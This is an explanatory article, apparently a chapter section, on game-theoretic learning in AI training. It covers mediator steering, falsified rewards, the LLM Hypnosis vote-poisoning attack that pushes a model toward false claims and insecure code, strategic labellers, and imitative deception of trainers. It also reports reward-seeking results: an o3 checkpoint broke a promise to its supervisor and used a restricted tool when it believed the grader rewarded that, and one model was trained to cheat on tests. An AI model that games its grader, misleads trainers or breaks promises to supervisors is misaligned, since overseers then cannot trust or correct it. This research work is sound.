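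A user's instructions to an agent can also affect single deals. In Project Deal, sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, asking for aggression had no statistically significant effect.

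## Overseers and adversaries who shape a model during training

Whoever supplies the feedback in a model's training can set all of the model's payoffs, whereas a user who reports a false cost changes only one number in an agent's payoffs. If the model is the learner, the optimizer may be an overseer who wants good behaviour or an attacker who falsifies part of the feedback. The roles can also be reversed, because a developer who adjusts training in response to what a model does is learning too, and a model that could foresee those adjustments could plan against them.

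### Teaching with consistent rewards

A learner with low swap regret resists manipulation but can still be taught, because the guarantee removes only what an optimizer could gain by changing its strategy over time. If an overseer gives a reward of 1 for every honest answer and 0 for every dishonest one, both Hedge and the Blum–Mansour algorithm learn to answer honestly.

Mean-based agents and agents with low swap regret can behave differently once the rewards stop. In the contract with three levels of effort, the mean-based agent kept making some effort for almost 600 rounds after the principal stopped paying. An agent with low swap regret would have to stop much sooner in a long game. So an overseer who keeps updating a model and hopes that a behaviour will outlast its reward is relying on the same slow adjustment that the principal exploited.

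### Steering with small payments

Some learners already have their own payoffs, and an overseer can only add to those payoffs. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a mediator must pay to bring several such learners to an equilibrium it chooses.

Take a stag hunt with two players. Hunting hare pays 1/2 whatever the other player does, while hunting stag pays 1 if both do it and 0 otherwise. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium, and learners can get stuck there. The mediator therefore makes two promises to anyone who hunts stag: a small bonus $\alpha$ in every case, and another 1 if the other player hunts hare. The payoffs to each player become:

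| | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | $1 + \alpha$ | $1 + \alpha$ |
| **Hunt hare** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hunting stag is now better whatever the other player does, so a no-regret learner hunts stag in nearly every round. Because the other player also does this, the mediator almost never has to pay the promised 1.

The same rule works for any equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In some games an alternative ties with the target action, and only the bonus separates them. Each round away from the target then adds at least $\alpha$ to the learner's regret, so a learner with a total regret of $R$ strays in at most $R/\alpha$ rounds. With two learners, the mediator's average payment to each is at most

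$$\alpha + \frac{R}{\alpha T}.$$

Suppose that $T$ is a million and $R$ is 1,000. The best bonus is then about 0.03, each learner strays in at most 3% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.06. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, both limits shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so in a game a hundred times longer they fall to 1% and 0.02.

The mediator's total payments still grow, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget $B$ is always enough. Their proof uses learners that stay at the bad equilibrium as long as the mediator's offers leave it an equilibrium. Otherwise, the learners choose moves that collect more than 1/2 in payments. This can happen at most $2B$ times before the budget runs out, so in a long game these rounds add too little regret to violate the no-regret condition.

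Steering is harder in games with sequential moves if the mediator sees only the moves players actually make. Zhang and colleagues construct an $n$-player stag hunt in which the mediator must persuade a player to leave the bad equilibrium without also paying in the good one. It can do this only by rewarding a situation that rarely occurs, and the reward must exceed $n/2$ to have any effect, so no fixed limit on single payments works for every such game. Steering is possible if the limit can rise with the length of the game, $T$, but their guarantee improves only at the rate $T^{-1/8}$. Some equilibria also require players to randomize, and for these the mediator may have to recommend moves as well as pay for them.

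### When the mediator does not know what the players want

The payment rule above requires the mediator to know which outcomes are equilibria, and therefore what the players' payoffs are. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes this requirement. Its mediator knows the rules of the game and its own goal, and sees only how each round ends.

The mediator learns the players' preferences by repeated halving. Suppose a player values action A at 0.3 more than action B. The player chooses B when paid 0.5 to do so but not when paid 0.25, so the mediator learns that the difference is between these two values and next tries a payment midway between them. Measuring differences to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many rounds. No method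 can do much better in the worst case.

The full algorithm alternates between learning payoffs, computing the equilibrium that is best for the mediator and steering the players towards it. Over $T$ rounds, the distance from that equilibrium shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the distance therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many.

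The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that every player keeps a separate learning record for each *context*, a label the mediator attaches to each round. Experiments in one context then don't affect learning in another. Without this separation, old totals can distort new tests, as they did in Brown and colleagues' games. A neural network uses the same parameters in every context, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption automatically.

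These results suit a platform that wants to coordinate agents belonging to different firms. In ordinary training, the overseer supplies the model's entire reward, and giving a high score takes no more resources than giving a low one. The overseer's main difficulty is therefore judging which behaviour deserves a high score.

### Falsified rewards

An attacker who can change the reported rewards does not need to exploit the learning algorithm. Suppose a coding model chooses between secure and insecure code for 1,000 rounds. The true reward is 1 for secure code and 0 for insecure code, but an attacker swaps the reported rewards in some evenly spread rounds.

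| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reported total, 400 rounds reversed | 600 | 400 |
| Reported total, 600 rounds reversed | 400 | 600 |

In the last case, a learner that always writes insecure code has no regret on the reported scores and, with only two actions, no swap regret either. Measured by the true scores, it has lost 1,000 points, but swap regret doesn't include this loss because it counts only the rewards that the learner receives.

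If $c_t$ is the largest error in any action's reported payoff in round $t$, then

$$\text{SwapReg}_{\text{true}} \;\le\; \text{SwapReg}_{\text{reported}} + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t .$$

The factor of 2 arises because one lie can both lower the score of a good action and raise the score of a bad one. A few false scores therefore do limited total damage, whichever rounds the attacker picks.

The attacker needs far fewer false scores when the true difference is small. Suppose users approve of secure code 52% of the time and insecure code 48% of the time, because most of them can't tell the two apart. An attacker who supplies 5% of the scores, and always gives secure code 0 and insecure code 1, lowers the average for secure code to 49.4% and raises the average for insecure code to 50.6%. Any share above about 4% would have been enough to put insecure code ahead.

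All of this is consistent with the theorem that low swap regret caps the optimizer's gain at the Stackelberg value. An attacker who controls enough of the scores can make any action the learner's best response by falsifying them in the same way every round. The attacker's Stackelberg value is therefore already the highest payoff it could want, so the cap does not constrain it.

### What one user's votes can change

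Some developers train their models on how ordinary users vote on answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a single malicious user could achieve this way. The attacker can choose prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write the answers or edit the training data. The developer later trains on the attacker's votes together with everyone else's. In the standard experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples.

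Before training, the model chose the attacker's false claims about invented entities in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose them in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The trained model also used an insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of ability would have missed the attack.

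The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial-news experiments, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false claims 73% of the time when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because most of it concerns other matters. In terms of the two-action example, the attacker supplied 1% of all the scores but perhaps nearly all the scores on the question it cared about.

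The attack worked much less well on open-ended questions about facts. When 10% to 40% of a training set of 1,000 to 5,000 examples was poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think code was an easier target because the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so the attack only had to make the model use it more often.

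Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains a model on single up or down votes. With DPO, which uses pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable to KTO's, but it is far smaller. They trained only two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and could not test the filters that commercial developers may apply to user feedback.

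### Labellers who exaggerate

Developers also pay people to compare answers, and these labellers may want to influence the resulting model. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof.

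One method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, then trains the model to maximize the total value across labellers. Suppose one of two labellers cares only about brevity and the other only about detail.

| | Brevity | Detail | Value to first labeller | Value to second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Answer B** | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

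With honest reports, A wins by 1 to 3/4. But the first labeller can respond as though they disliked detail as much as they like brevity. Their reported value for A then drops to 0, and B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first labeller gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeller.

A single labeller can do much more harm by exaggerating. The method infers the strength of a preference from its consistency, so someone who always picks the same kind of answer appears to care more than someone who picks it 60% of the time. Suppose ten labellers each value an accurate answer at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. An eleventh gains 0.01 from an inaccurate answer that rhymes, and the other ten gain nothing from it. If the eleventh labeller pretends to value the rhyming answer at 10, it wins by 10 to 9.9, and the true total falls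 from 9.9 to 0.01.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, only about $1/k$ of the best possible total value to the labellers. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule without randomness must either follow one fixed voter or choose among at most two options. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all of them value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, whereas following one labeller yields only about 1. Choosing that labeller at random doesn't raise the total.

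Their remedy is to take the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature instead of the average. If three labellers have weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and the third labeller can't raise it by claiming a weight of 100. In the example with eleven labellers, the median weight on rhyme is 0, so the accurate answer wins. Because the weights are only estimates, the method also assumes the least favourable values that fit the data.

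This method avoids the $1/k$ limit only under extra assumptions. The main one is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. That assumption fails in the example with answers A and B, because neither answer combines a brevity of 3/4 with a detail of 1/2. Labellers' values must also be a weighted sum of known features. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, a labeller who lies can still gain an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, or more if the comparisons provide little information about some of the policies that a lie could produce.

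The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If six labellers have a weight of 1 on some feature and five have a weight of −10, the median is 1 although the average is −4. The guarantee that the model approaches the best total requires the median to approach the average as more labellers join, which a lopsided split like this prevents. The bound on the loss is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

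leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so the number of comparisons from each has to grow faster than the square of the number of labellers.

### When the trainer is the one learning

The model responds to the developer's feedback, but the developer also learns from the model, for example by testing which rewards produce a behaviour and then adjusting them. An optimizer that infers a learner's payoffs from its responses assumes that those responses are sincere.

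Suppose a task is worth 1 to an employer and costs a worker 0.2. The employer does not know the worker's cost, so it tries different payments to find the lowest the worker will accept. A sincere worker accepts anything above 0.2, so the employer ends up paying about 0.2 and keeping about 0.8. But if the worker refuses every offer below 0.6, the employer settles on 0.6, and each side gains 0.4. The worker gives up some profitable offers while the employer experiments, but makes up for this later if the relationship lasts.

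More data does not help the employer, because a worker whose true cost was 0.6 would produce the same data. Low swap regret does not help either, because refusing every offer below 0.6 is a fixed strategy. The worker could even hold out for 0.95, since the employer would still rather pay that than leave the task undone.

Game theorists call this *imitative deception*. Georgios Birmpas, Jiarui Gan and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under several assumptions about how the leader learns, a follower can compute near-optimal payoffs to imitate. The theory applies to a trained model only if the model has something to gain from later training decisions, can predict how its current behaviour affects them, and acts on that prediction.

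### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A weaker condition that is easier to test is whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls such behaviour *reward-seeking*. The definition covers models that pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself and models that pursue it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

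When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. One set describes a grader that rewards a feature $f$ and a developer who prefers its opposite. The other set reverses the two. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies then produce $f$:

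$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f).$$

They used documents instead of a prompt because a model may recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

They applied this to saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

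| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the documents claimed about the grader. After the model read them, nobody rewarded or penalized it for keeping this promise. Someone who can change a model's beliefs about its grader may therefore be able to steer it without changing its rewards.

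The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

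To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. That version's grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

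A model's written reasoning does not always show when its actions are aimed at the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that two o3 checkpoints took such actions in 39–42% of their transcripts on targeted tests, but mentioned the grader in only 30–32%.

Reward-seeking makes honest steering harder. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, it may stop once it believes no grader is watching. Penalizing bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

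The o3 result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Which behaviours training strengthens

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of tasks in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a behaviour. If a share $\pi$ of a model's attempts show the behaviour, and these attempts score $\bar A$ better than average, each batch of training raises the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

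$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A ,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. Beam's developers fitted the constant to a single run and used the formula to predict how much the reward would rise on different parts of training. The factor $\pi$ is the one that separates a plain policy gradient from Hedge, so a rare behaviour grows slowly at first even if it scores well.

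A rough calculation shows how a variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking. Suppose each type of task has its own trick, which appears in 10% of attempts at that type. Reasoning about the grader appears in 1% of all attempts and scores equally well. With one type of task, the trick grows ten times as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 100 types in equal numbers, each trick appears in 0.1% of all attempts, so reasoning about the grader grows ten times as fast as any single trick.

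*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They intend these measurements as a common basis for testing the so far mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread. The Olmo 3 replication can't settle whether training diversity explains the difference from o3, because the two models also differ in many other ways.
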